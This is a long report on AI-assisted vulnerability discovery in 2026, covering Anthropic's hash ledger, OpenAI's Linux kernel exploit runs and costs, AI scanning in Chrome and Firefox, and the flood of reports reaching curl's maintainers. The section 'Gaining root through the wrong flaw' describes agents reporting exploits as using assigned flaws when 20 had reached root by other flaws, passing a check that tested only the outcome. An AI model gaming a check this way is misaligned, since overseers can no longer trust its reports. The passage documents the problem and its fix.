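Some maintainers value Anthropic's reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that the reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Arapov found them especially useful when they came with a working demonstration, because an engineer could verify the flaw immediately. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes Mythos-based scans of two Apache projects as specific and well reasoned, although a donation from Anthropic paid for the work that followed.

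### The ledger of sealed reports

Anthropic can't publish the details of an unpatched flaw without helping attackers, but if it publishes only totals, nobody can check them. Its partial solution is the ledger, where it publishes a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Even a tiny change to the document produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the hash.

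The document behind each hash contains the project's name, the exact version of the code, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the document. Anyone can then calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. If the two hashes match, Anthropic had already written that exact report when it published the hash, and not after someone else announced the flaw.

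A matching hash does not prove that the flaw was real, new or serious. It also does not prove the "date committed" beside the entry, which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the company calculated or published the hash. Outsiders can verify only when the hash appeared online, and Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice by late August. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November, so about four-fifths of the candidates were not in it.

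Still, the ledger makes it harder for Anthropic to hide its mistakes. The company never removes a hash, so the 419 entries it had withdrawn by November and the 1,654 duplicates remain visible. Outsiders can also compare published reports with each project's history. In September, Garrity found 18 published findings that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Under Anthropic's definition, those patches should not count towards its total of patched flaws.

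The ledger and the dashboard differ most on fixes. In November, the dashboard showed 629 patched flaws, but only 217 ledger entries were marked as fixed, so outsiders cannot yet use the ledger to confirm the other 412 patches. Some gap is expected, because Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing the technical details. But the dashboard already showed 421 patches on 26 August, and the 45-day wait for those had ended by 10 October. Anthropic therefore seems to be late in publishing many patched flaws as well as its overdue ones.

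## OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI has searched the Linux kernel several times with successive models. Because the code is largely the same each time, the results show how quickly the number of flaws found and the price of finding them have changed. In 2025, an outside researcher using an OpenAI model found one new kernel flaw. In October 2026, OpenAI's own agents found 948 flaws in a single run, some of which other people had already found.

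### One new flaw in a hundred runs

The 2025 flaw was in ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* describes how Heelan found it almost by accident. While auditing ksmbd by hand, Heelan had found another flaw, in the login code, and used it to test OpenAI's o3 model. This earlier flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program releases a block of memory and later uses it again, although the block may by then hold data that an attacker chose.

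Unlike Big Sleep, o3 had no tools and could not run code. Heelan gave it about 3,300 lines of code and a short explanation of ksmbd, asked it to look for use-after-free flaws, and repeated the request 100 times. o3 found the known flaw in 8 runs and reported no flaw in 66. Another 28 reports described flaws that did not exist. These figures total 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in 3 runs out of 100, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet never found it.

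A success rate of 8% is usable if runs are cheap, since ten runs would find the flaw more often than not. But Heelan had selected the code knowing where the flaw was. When he gave o3 the code for every SMB command, about 12,000 lines, it found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs.

Another report from those runs described a flaw that Heelan had not known about. SMB allows two connections to share one session. If one of them logs off, ksmbd releases the user's record without waiting for the other connection, which may still be using it. Kernel developers have since merged a fix, according to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*.

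The report also revealed a mistake in the fix Heelan had proposed for the login flaw. That fix erased the record's address just after releasing the record. The logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because the other connection could use the record between the two steps. Some of o3's reports on the login flaw had mentioned this problem. Heelan doubted that anyone would have read them carefully enough to notice, because there were about 50 bad reports for every good one.

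### From 24 exploits to 948

A year later, OpenAI's models could do much of the checking themselves. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced in June that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, had identified hundreds of possible kernel flaws. The model also wrote 24 working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break a security rule. These exploits were for local privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account gains the powers of root, the administrator account, as with Copy Fail. Thomas, in *OpenAI a reproduit 948 façons d’obtenir les droits root sur Linux*, points out that such flaws do not by themselves let an outsider into a computer.

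In July, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 privilege-escalation exploits for $513,690, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI*. The October run used a newer model that OpenAI had not yet released.

| Run in 2026 | Model | Privilege-escalation results | Model fees | Fees per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 24 | Not published | Unknown |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | $3,090 |
| October | Unreleased model | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,280 |

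Between July and October, spending rose by a factor of 2.4 and the number of results by a factor of 5.7. Extra spending on a search usually finds fewer flaws per dollar, because the easiest ones turn up first. The lower cost per result therefore probably reflects a better model or a better process, though the published figures don't separate the two. The June result is harder to compare because its cost is unknown and its 24 exploits cover only the flaws the model had demonstrated automatically.

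In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported over 400 flaws that could lead to privilege escalation in "a popular operating system kernel", which it did not name but which may have been Linux. If so, some of those flaws may be among October's 948. Some of the flaws found in June and July may be too, so adding the runs together could count a flaw more than once.

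### The October run, stage by stage

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* gives the fullest account of the October run. OpenAI searched the latest kernel and tested its findings on machines running an ordinary desktop version of Linux.

The first group of agents picked out the parts of the kernel that matter for security and that a user with few privileges can reach. They selected 5,034 targets containing about 2.8 million of the kernel's more than 40 million lines of code, or 7%. The run therefore provides little evidence about flaws in the other 93%, although an ordinary user would be less likely to reach them.

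A second group read the selected code and reported 2,308 candidates within 12 hours, about one for every 1,200 lines. OpenAI's researchers could not have checked that many by hand, and their main difficulty was deciding which were real and which the kernel's maintainers should see first.

Triage agents then tried to trigger each candidate inside an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that can crash without harming anything else. In 30 hours, they reproduced 1,724, or 74.7%. This is a much higher rate than Heelan's one good report in about 50, though o3 could not test its ideas. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* calls the remaining 584 candidates false positives. Some may be real, because flaws that depend on exact timing, like the one in ksmbd's logoff code, can be hard to trigger.

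The next stage ranked the flaws by what the agents could demonstrate. According to Punto Informatico, 1,238 of the reproduced candidates appeared to allow privilege escalation and 313 appeared to leak information. Other agents then tried to write exploits that worked with Linux's standard protections switched on, and succeeded for 1,169 of the first group and 291 of the second. A working exploit is better evidence of severity than a model's rating, which in Anthropic's case was often higher than the maintainers' rating. In a sample of 166 exploits, ten techniques were new to both OpenAI's researchers and the outside kernel experts they consulted.

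Grouping the 1,169 privilege-escalation exploits by underlying flaw left 948 distinct flaws, so almost one exploit in five was a duplicate. The 1,724 reproduced candidates probably include duplicates too.

Finally, agents wrote a patch for each of the 948 flaws. These patches were proposals that kernel developers had not yet accepted, although some headlines and news reports say OpenAI "patched" all the flaws. In Team Atlanta's later tests on the flaws from DARPA's competition, about a fifth of the patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong. OpenAI's security researchers review each exploit, patch and severity rating before they send anything to the kernel's maintainers.

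### Gaining root through the wrong flaw

In an earlier run, the agents reported 200 successful root exploits, each supposedly using a flaw that OpenAI had assigned. Human reviewers found that 20 of these exploits had gained root through a different, previously unknown flaw.

Those 20 exploits worked and used real flaws, but the automatic test checked only that an agent became root, not how. If nobody had noticed that the agents used flaws other than the assigned ones, OpenAI could have told maintainers that an assigned flaw gave root access when no one had shown that it did. The flaw the agent actually used might have gone unreported, and a patch for the assigned flaw would not have stopped the exploit.

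OpenAI tightened the agents' instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the intended flaw. An error rate of 10% would have affected about 117 of the 1,169 exploits in the October total. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often the new check is wrong.

### What the $1.2 million covers

The October run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, which pay for access to OpenAI's models through its programming interface. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a cost of roughly $1,280 per flaw, which is the total divided by 948. That total also covers the 291 information-leak exploits and the testing of unsuccessful candidates. The run cost about 43 cents per line of code searched.

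The API bill leaves out several other costs:

- the salaries of the people who designed the process and reviewed its results
- the computers that ran the virtual machines
- any earlier trial runs, including the one with the 20 misattributed exploits
- the work of kernel maintainers and Linux distributions, who have to check the patches and get them to users.

Review could easily be a large part of the total cost. If checking an exploit and its patch took four hours, at the $70 an hour that the Purdue and Google researchers assumed for a junior engineer, review would add $280 per flaw, or about $265,000 for all 948. Kernel security experts usually earn more than $70 an hour. But API credits are priced for customers, so the computing may have cost OpenAI less.

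OpenAI also tried its agents on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers who break into a hardened Linux kernel. The agents produced 21 privilege-escalation exploits and 25 information leaks in 112 hours, for $32,936. That is about $1,570 per privilege-escalation exploit, slightly more than on the ordinary desktop system. For comparison, kernelCTF had accepted 26 privilege-escalation exploits in 2026 that used previously unknown flaws.

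### Why the prize money is hypothetical

OpenAI compared its costs with the prizes at two hacking contests. Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 for a Linux privilege-escalation exploit, and TyphoonPWN has paid $70,000. At those prices, 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, or 16 to 55 times the API bill.

Nobody has offered to buy 948 exploits at those prices. Contests pay well for a few exploits partly because they have been rare, and a supply of hundreds would presumably lower the price. A flaw can also lose its contest value if someone else reports it. OpenAI gives the example of a Firefox flaw it had found, which Mozilla patched two days before May's Pwn2Own contest in Berlin. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. Many of the 948 kernel flaws would have lost value in the same way, because other people were already reporting or fixing them.

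The comparison with kernelCTF is closer but also hypothetical. OpenAI estimated that its 21 exploits would earn about $1.5 million if the programme accepted them, and called its process "net profitable" on that basis. But it tested them on an adapted version of the target, and Google has discretion over whether to reward an exploitation technique as new.

Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* claims that human discovery of the flaws would have cost OpenAI over $66 million. A contest prize doesn't measure the cost of human work, because many contestants spend months searching and win nothing, while a lucky winner may earn far more than the work cost. The prizes are more useful as a guide to an attacker's incentives. If an exploit that once sold for $20,000 can cost about $1,280 in model fees, many more people can afford one.

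### How many of the 948 were new

The scan and the human analysis took ten days. By the end, 61 of the 948 flaws had fixes in the main kernel code, 43 had patches staged for inclusion, and 299 were being reported or publicly discussed. If these groups don't overlap, they cover 403 flaws, or 43% of the total.

It is unclear how many of the 403 OpenAI had reported itself. It was sending reports to the maintainers, starting with the most serious flaws, so some of the quick fixes may have been responses. But OpenAI also thanked the wider security community for its own findings, which suggests that others had found a good number of the same flaws. Sixty-one fixes in ten days would also be fast if OpenAI had reported all of them, since its researchers had to review each flaw before reporting it, and Copy Fail took nine days from report to fix.

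Only 545 of the 948 flaws therefore had no known fix, report or public discussion by the end of the exercise. Other searchers may have privately reported some of these. If OpenAI was the first to find only those 545, the model fees would come to about $2,230 per new flaw, compared with $1,280 per flaw across all 948.

Many others are also searching the kernel. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Claude Code to find several remotely exploitable kernel flaws. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has also helped find kernel flaws, and that the number of kernel CVEs per release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000.

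If two companies find the same flaw independently, both can honestly count it in their totals, even though credit usually goes to whoever reports it first. Adding the totals of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would therefore exaggerate how many flaws they had found between them. The amount of overlap also affects estimates of how many flaws remain.

A second finder can appear quickly. The finder of Dirty Frag, another kernel flaw, reported it privately on 30 April 2026, and on 7 May an unrelated person published an exploit, according to The Record. No patch existed yet. The first finder then published a full account at the maintainers' request. Nobody knows whether the second used an AI model.

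### Patch the Planet

OpenAI is sending its remaining kernel reports and patches through Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with Trail of Bits. The two companies launched it in June 2026 to help open-source maintainers fix flaws as well as find them. Security engineers ask a project's maintainers what help they want. They then search for flaws with OpenAI's models, check each finding by hand and remove duplicates before reporting the results. They also write and test patches, and the maintainers decide which to accept.

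The programme uses several kinds of search besides the zlib fuzzing campaign. One system takes a project's old CVEs and looks for similar mistakes in the current code, much as Big Sleep did with recent changes to SQLite. Another gives the same input to several programs that implement the same standard. If their outputs differ, at least one may be wrong. This is normally slow to set up because someone has to write code to connect each program to the test, but the models wrote most of that code within days.

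The programme covered 19 projects in its first week. Trail of Bits submitted 64 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and maintainers merged 37 of them, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*. It also filed 51 public issues, and maintainers had closed 19 of them with a fix. These figures exclude private reports, and some of the pull requests added tests or features rather than fixing a vulnerability. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, responded fastest, writing and merging eight fixes within hours.

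The programme has grown quickly since then. The table compares the totals on OpenAI's website on two dates.

| | 11 August 2026 | 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codebases under review | 41 | 65 |
| Issues identified | 858 | 1,885 |
| Patches produced | 263 | 661 |
| Patches accepted upstream | 143 | 458 |

Between these dates, Patch the Planet identified about 12.5 issues a day and maintainers accepted 3.8 patches a day. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic reported about 41 flaws a day and maintainers patched 3.1. One likely reason Patch the Planet had more patches accepted from fewer findings is that it supplied tested patches with its reports, but the projects and the kinds of issue also differ. By November, maintainers had accepted 69% of the patches that OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists as produced.

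Trail of Bits maintains a separate dashboard, which shows that "issues" are not always vulnerabilities. At the end of October, it listed 2,036 potential bugs, including reports closed during triage. Of these, 466 had merged fixes and 213 had fixes that maintainers had not yet merged. The remaining 1,357 were in a single category for reported and confirmed bugs, so the totals do not show how many had been confirmed. One entry concerns documentation that wrongly describes some secret values as encrypted. Hundreds more are in Scapy, a Python tool for creating and inspecting network traffic, and many of those only make it stop recording. Some entries appear to be duplicates, such as two Scapy entries with nearly identical titles about the same kind of malformed industrial-control message stopping a recording.

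The cost of each fix is unknown. OpenAI has committed $17 million in API credits and direct support to open-source security, but that money also pays for work outside the programme. Trail of Bits assigned its entire security research organisation to the first round, which suggests that expert labour is a major expense. Its engineers say that finding bugs is now the easy part and that most of the effort goes into confirming them, judging their severity and writing patches that maintainers will accept.

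### How many of the 948 have fixes

The latest published count of fixes for the 948 kernel flaws appears to date from the end of the ten-day exercise, when 61 flaws (6%) had a fix in the main kernel code. Including the 43 staged patches raises the share to 11%. The number of fixes has probably risen since, because OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports and patches by early November, but neither its programme totals nor the Trail of Bits dashboard includes a separate figure for the kernel.

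OpenAI's researchers advise users to assume, until they install a kernel with the fixes, that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account can become root. They also recommend adding barriers, such as running untrusted programs in separate virtual machines, so that one kernel flaw does not expose everything else on the computer.

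## Chrome and Firefox: checking code before release

OpenAI and Anthropic send most of their open-source findings to outside maintainers. Google and Mozilla search their own browsers, so they employ the people who run the searches and many of the people who write the fixes. Firefox is open source, and Chrome takes most of its code from Chromium, an open-source project that Google leads. Both companies can also move more developers onto repairs when a search finds too many flaws for the current ones to handle, and can block a faulty change before it reaches users.

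### From scan to patch in Chrome

In early 2026, Chrome's security team built an agent that used Google's Gemini models to search the whole browser, whereas Big Sleep had found bugs mainly in V8, which runs JavaScript, and in the graphics code. One flaw the new agent found had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. Browsers run web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits what a malicious page can do. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), an attacker who had already taken over that process could have used the flaw to make Chrome read files on the user's computer.

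Google then expanded the system. It now scans the same code repeatedly with several models, including some that anyone can download. Repetition helps because a single run can easily miss a flaw. The agents also have a knowledge base containing every earlier Chrome CVE and the project's entire Git history, the record of who changed which lines and when. They can use these records for variant analysis, as Big Sleep did with SQLite. A critic agent then reviews the findings to remove false ones.

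Chrome's tools then triage incoming reports by reproducing them on isolated machines, estimating their severity and sending them to the right developers, according to The Chromium Projects' *Quarterly Updates* (2026). Other agents write candidate patches and tests. For the toy parser, a patch might reject names longer than eight bytes, and the test would give the parser a nine-byte name. If a developer later removed the length check, the test would fail.

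Big Sleep now runs on V8 as a fully automated pipeline. V8's developers made this possible by adding test modes that separate crashes in released features from crashes in experimental ones, and by documenting which crashes count as security flaws. According to the Chromium Projects, which give no measured error rate, the agents can now validate every discovery and report only real bugs.

### How many of the 1,072 fixes came from AI

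Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. That is an average of 536 per version, compared with fewer than 47 for the earlier ones.

The later counts in the table come from Avertium's *Google Chrome 152 Released with 327 Security Fixes, 10 Critical Vulnerabilities*, Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for Chrome 153, ASCII.jp's *深刻度”重大”も Google Chromeに204件の脆弱性 修正版を提供中* and PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws* (2026). The count for Chrome 150 is the 1,072 minus the count for Chrome 149's first release, so it may include smaller updates to either version.

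| Chrome version | Date in 2026 | Security fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 5 June | 429 |
| 150 | June | About 643 |
| 151 | July | 370 |
| 152 | August | 327 |
| 153 | September | 230 |
| 158 | 17 November | 204 |
| 158, later update | 1 December | 229 |

Fixes per release have fallen since June, but this is weak evidence that Chrome is running out of flaws. Google has been moving from monthly to fortnightly versions, so each one now covers less time. The two updates to Chrome 158 contain 433 fixes in total, slightly more than Chrome 149 had at release. By late July, Google had patched over 1,800 Chrome bugs in 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*. The later releases in the table bring the year's total to at least 2,790, not counting versions 154 to 157, which the table omits.

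Google attributes the surge to AI but does not say how many of the 1,072 flaws AI found. The closest available figure is the share of flaws that Google itself reported, which was 371 of 429 (86%) in Chrome 149, according to Particle News' *Chrome 149 Patches 429 Vulnerabilities in Single Update* (2026), and 349 of 370 (94%) in Chrome 151, according to The Hacker News (2026). Google's reports also include flaws found by fuzzers and by its staff, and some outside researchers use AI too, so these figures do not measure what AI found, although some headlines treat them that way. Release notes such as Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for Chrome 151 list who reported each flaw and when, but not how it was found.

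If older methods continued to produce fewer than 47 fixes per version, they accounted for less than 9% of the 1,072 fixes. Most of the rest probably came from AI, used by either Google or outsiders.

Google's repeated scans also missed serious flaws that others found. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that an unreleased Claude model found Chrome flaws that received 62 CVEs, all patched by Chrome 156. Thirteen of them allowed an escape from the sandbox. An Anthropic researcher reported ten of the 21 critical flaws fixed in the 1 December update, though PCQuest notes that Google did not explicitly credit Claude with all ten.

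### Mozilla's count for Firefox

Mozilla publishes a better breakdown than Google. Its work with Anthropic began in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports about Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, including 22 security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla then built its own search system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure.

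The system starts many temporary virtual machines and gives an agent in each one a particular file to search. The agent has to write and run a test case that demonstrates any bug it finds. Mozilla had asked older models, such as GPT-4, to find flaws just by reading code, but they raised too many false alarms to be useful. Running the tests solved much of that problem. The rest of the pipeline removes duplicates and tracks each bug until Mozilla ships a fix.

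With Claude Mythos Preview, this system found 271 of the security bugs Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, released in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also accounts for the other security bugs fixed that month. The figures for three of the groups below are approximate because Mozilla describes them only as rough thirds of 111 bugs.

| How the bug was found | Fixed in April 2026 |
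|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other models in the same system | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

Mozilla's AI system therefore found about 345 of the 423 bugs, or 82%. In 2025, Mozilla usually fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month, counting those found by any method. Fuzzing and other methods still found at least that many in April, so the AI system's finds were in addition to the usual number.

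The 271 vulnerabilities were hard to find in the public records. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* counted just over 40 CVEs for Firefox 150, only three of them credited to Claude, and inferred that many of the bugs were minor or didn't qualify for a CVE. Mozilla later explained that it groups bugs found by its own staff under shared CVEs, so three CVEs covered 316 bugs, including one that covered 154. The three CVEs credited to Claude were for earlier reports from Anthropic, separate from the 271.

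Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs "high", 80 "moderate" and 11 "low". A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. It doesn't mean that anyone has built a working attack. Mozilla usually bases the rating on the type of memory error and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit it. Most such bugs would give an attacker control only of a sandboxed process, and the attacker would need another flaw to escape the sandbox.

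Many of the bugs had gone unnoticed through years of testing. In one, an HTML table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed a 16-bit field. The SQLite and FFmpeg flaws also involved the limits of 16-bit numbers. A bug in the code for transforming XML documents was 20 years old.

Mozilla's developers fixed an average of 14 security bugs a day in April, while maintainers of all the open-source projects that Anthropic had contacted together patched about three of its reported flaws a day. Anthropic's business customers were also faster than those maintainers, using Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic said this was largely because they were fixing their own code, which is probably right. But Google and Mozilla announce the flaws they have fixed and not how many remain unfixed, so the share of findings fixed may differ less than the speed.

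Mozilla's speed also required a lot of labour. More than 100 people contributed code, and others handled triage, testing and releases. Neither company appears to have published its model fees or the hours its staff spent. By the time Chrome 149 was released, Google had paid outside researchers about $209,000 for reporting 58 of the flaws fixed in it, or about $3,600 each on average. That figure covers only the reward for reporting a flaw.

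### Stopping flaws in new changes

A count of old flaws found doesn't show whether new code is becoming safer. Fixing Chrome's 13-year-old flaw left the browser with one fewer, but developers may have added several others the same day. To learn how often new flaws are added, researchers need to examine code changes as developers make them.

Google now uses AI models to check changes to Chrome's code before release. Developers submit each change to a queue, where automated tests run before it joins the main code. Alongside these tests, the models examine the changed lines and flag dangerous patterns, such as a pointer to memory that the program has already freed. In May 2026, this scan stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching production.

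Some changes create a flaw in code they don't touch. Suppose every part of a program that calls the toy parser first limits names to eight bytes. The parser is then safe in practice, despite its missing check. If a developer later raises the limit to 16 bytes in another file, the parser becomes vulnerable although nobody has edited it. The changed lines show only a larger number, so scanning them alone would not reveal the flaw. Google therefore also uses models to work out how a change affects the rest of the code.

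The final of DARPA's competition provides some independent evidence that models are good at examining code changes, because most of the planted flaws that only the AI systems found were in challenges about a particular change. Mozilla also expects its system to work at least as well on changes as on whole files. In May, it planned to start scanning changes "in the near future", so all its published results concern flaws already in Firefox.

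Google's count of 20 flaws stopped in May directly measures new flaws prevented. But it covers one month and doesn't show how well the scan works, because three other numbers are missing.

The most important number is how many flaws the scan missed. Stopping 20 flaws in May would mean catching 80% of them if developers submitted 25, but only 9% if they submitted 220. Google could estimate the misses by using the Git history to trace each flaw it finds later to the change that introduced it, and the date of that change. It could also plant flaws in test changes, as DARPA's organisers did.

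Google has also not said how many changes it scanned. Twenty flaws in 1,000 changes would suggest much riskier development than 20 in 20,000. Developers have to examine every warning, so without the number of false alarms, it is unclear how much of their time the scan wastes. They may start to ignore the warnings if most of them are wrong.

Even with all these numbers, the scan's contribution would be somewhat uncertain, because fuzzers, testers and human reviewers would probably have caught some of the 20 flaws before release. Google's figure also doesn't separate changes written by people from changes written with AI.

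### CodeMender and rewriting unsafe code

Google DeepMind's patch-writing agent, CodeMender, can repair known flaws or rewrite code before anyone finds a flaw in it. It uses Google's Gemini Deep Think models to debug the program and identify the cause of the flaw, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Open-source projects accepted 72 security fixes from CodeMender in its first six months, an average of 12 a month, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Some of these projects had as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Google DeepMind did not say how many patches maintainers had rejected, so the acceptance rate is unknown. There appears to be no newer total, although CodeMender now also writes patches for OSS-Fuzz.

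Rewriting code can prevent a whole class of flaws. In the toy parser, `memcpy` receives the address of `name` but not its size, so it can't detect that nine bytes are too many. Chrome's developers are replacing such addresses with "spans", which carry the size along with the address and let the program check every access. By July, 97% of the code that Chrome's own developers maintain compiled without warnings under strict rules for buffers. They are now extending the rules to important graphics libraries and replacing some of the most error-prone code, such as image decoders, with Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. Google expects AI to speed up rewrites that would once have taken years.

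Outside researchers escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour, so Mozilla locked those templates in the privileged part of the browser. When its staff later read the logs of the AI system they use to search for flaws, they found many attempts to escape the same way, and the lock had blocked all of them.

### A public fix can guide attackers

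Because Chromium is open source, its fixes are often public before Chrome's users receive them. Google usually restricts access to the bug report until most users have updated, but anyone can read the changed code. An attacker can compare the old and new versions, find the flaw, and attack users who don't have the fix yet.

This probably happened in August 2026. Developers added a fix for a V8 flaw, CVE-2026-85046, to Chromium's public code on 7 August, but it did not reach the stable version of Chrome until 3 September. On 28 August, the security company Proofpoint saw a Chinese-aligned espionage group using the flaw against organisations in the United States. Three other groups soon used the same attack software, according to Proofpoint's *Once in a BlueMoon* (2026). The software also used a second V8 flaw that had been fixed in the public code but not in the released browser. Proofpoint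 thinks the attack software's developer probably worked from the public fixes, and found signs, but no proof, that the developer had used AI.

Google's records show that some flaws take much longer than the one or two days it describes for triage, fixing, testing and release. Google released the V8 fix 27 days after it was written. Its *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for a September update to Chrome 152 lists a critical flaw that Google had reported internally on 10 June, at least 83 days earlier.

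Google is trying to shorten the wait by releasing updates more often. Besides a new version every two weeks, it publishes weekly security updates and is testing two a week. If the weekly updates ran on schedule in August, about three went out without the V8 fix. More frequent updates would have protected users from that attack only if Google had also included the fix sooner.

Chrome downloads updates in the background but doesn't apply them until it restarts, and many people keep a browser open for weeks. Since version 150, Chrome on macOS has restarted itself when an update is ready and no windows are open. Google is also developing "dynamic patching", which would replace parts of the running browser one at a time, so most updates wouldn't need a full restart.

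Chrome also has an upstream patch gap because it ships about 1,700 outside components, many of them open-source libraries like those that Anthropic and OpenAI search for flaws. Google is moving all the outside components to automated updates, with checks for unsafe updates.

Other browsers and Linux distributions that use Chromium face the same delay with Google's fixes, and faster releases give them more work. On 16 November, Debian (2026) listed 303 open Chromium security issues in its trixie release. A newer version had been available for ten days, and Google released another on 17 November.

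## The work left to maintainers

Google and Mozilla pay the people who fix their browsers, but most open-source projects can't pay their maintainers. The search costs that Anthropic and OpenAI publish don't include the time maintainers spend on the reports they receive. The fullest record of that time comes from curl, a data-transfer tool that runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time and has written about its security reports for years.

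### Invented reports and the end of curl's bounty

In May 2025, someone sent curl's developers a report of a new way to attack its code for HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol. The report included a demonstration and the output of a debugging session, but the function it described did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was fake. Stenberg said in a talk that he wasted far too much time on it (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

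Maintainers call reports that a model writes and nobody checks "AI slop". In the first half of 2025, slop made up about 20% of the security reports that curl received. Only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), compared with about one in six in earlier years.

Stenberg blamed the slop partly on curl's bug bounty, which paid outsiders between $500 and $10,000 for each real flaw they reported. The bounty had worked well since 2019, and by July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each. But models let people try for a bounty with almost no effort. Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg announced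 in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

AI tools were also helping curl. Stenberg had used them to find more than 100 bugs that compilers, static analysers, fuzzers and audits had all missed. In his weekly email of 13 December 2025, he wrote that two of that week's six reports to curl were clearly slop, but that people using AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. He thought the tools worked well when a capable person checked their output.

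### Better reports, and many more of them

Slop had almost disappeared from the reports sent to curl by spring 2026, but the number of reports kept rising. The table combines figures that Stenberg gave at different times.

| Period | Reports to curl | Share that were real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 2 a week | About 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| April 2026 | About double the average rate for 2025 | 15–16% |
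| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | Not given |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% |

Ending the bounty probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement. Four days after it ended, Stenberg saw little difference. Report quality rose in March, and maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Python, Wireshark and wolfSSL, described the same trend in an informal poll cited in Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Better models would explain a change across so many projects at once.

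The main problem for maintainers is now the number of reports. On one day in May, curl received 18, as many as it used to get in two months, according to Stenberg's email of 18 May 2026. Someone has to verify each report and judge its importance. If the flaw is real, they also have to write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code, and write an advisory for users.

Stenberg estimated in 2025 that each report occupied three or four members of curl's seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, so one report a day would take the team about 10 to 84 hours a week. Some members may have only three hours a week for curl.

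At $70 an hour, the rate used earlier for a junior engineer, handling a report would cost $105 to $840. If 15–16% of reports are real vulnerabilities, each confirmed vulnerability takes roughly $700 to $5,400 of the team's time. OpenAI's model fees of about $1,280 per kernel flaw fall within that range. These figures are rough because Stenberg estimated the handling time when slop was common, and his estimate may not include the work of fixing a flaw. Some of the time spent on the other reports is still useful, since about 43% of this year's reports described an ordinary bug.

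The work also affects people's health. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his working hours, and that he worried about his teammates. The team refused all vulnerability reports in July, and within days its members felt relieved and went back to improving features and documentation. Stenberg had promised paying customers support throughout the month, but no new company signed up for paid support.

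### Reports that maintainers value

By November 2026, curl's team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg's blog. That equals the number the bounty had produced in six years. Almost all were of low or medium severity.

An Anthropic researcher using the OSS Scanner reported the worst flaw in September. It was a use-after-free that could let a malicious server run code on a computer uploading a file to it, though only under conditions Stenberg considers very unlikely. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the flaw, and the team confirmed it within hours. They then shortened their release schedule by two weeks and shipped the fix 29 days after the report. Stenberg called the report "awesome" and recommended that others read it.

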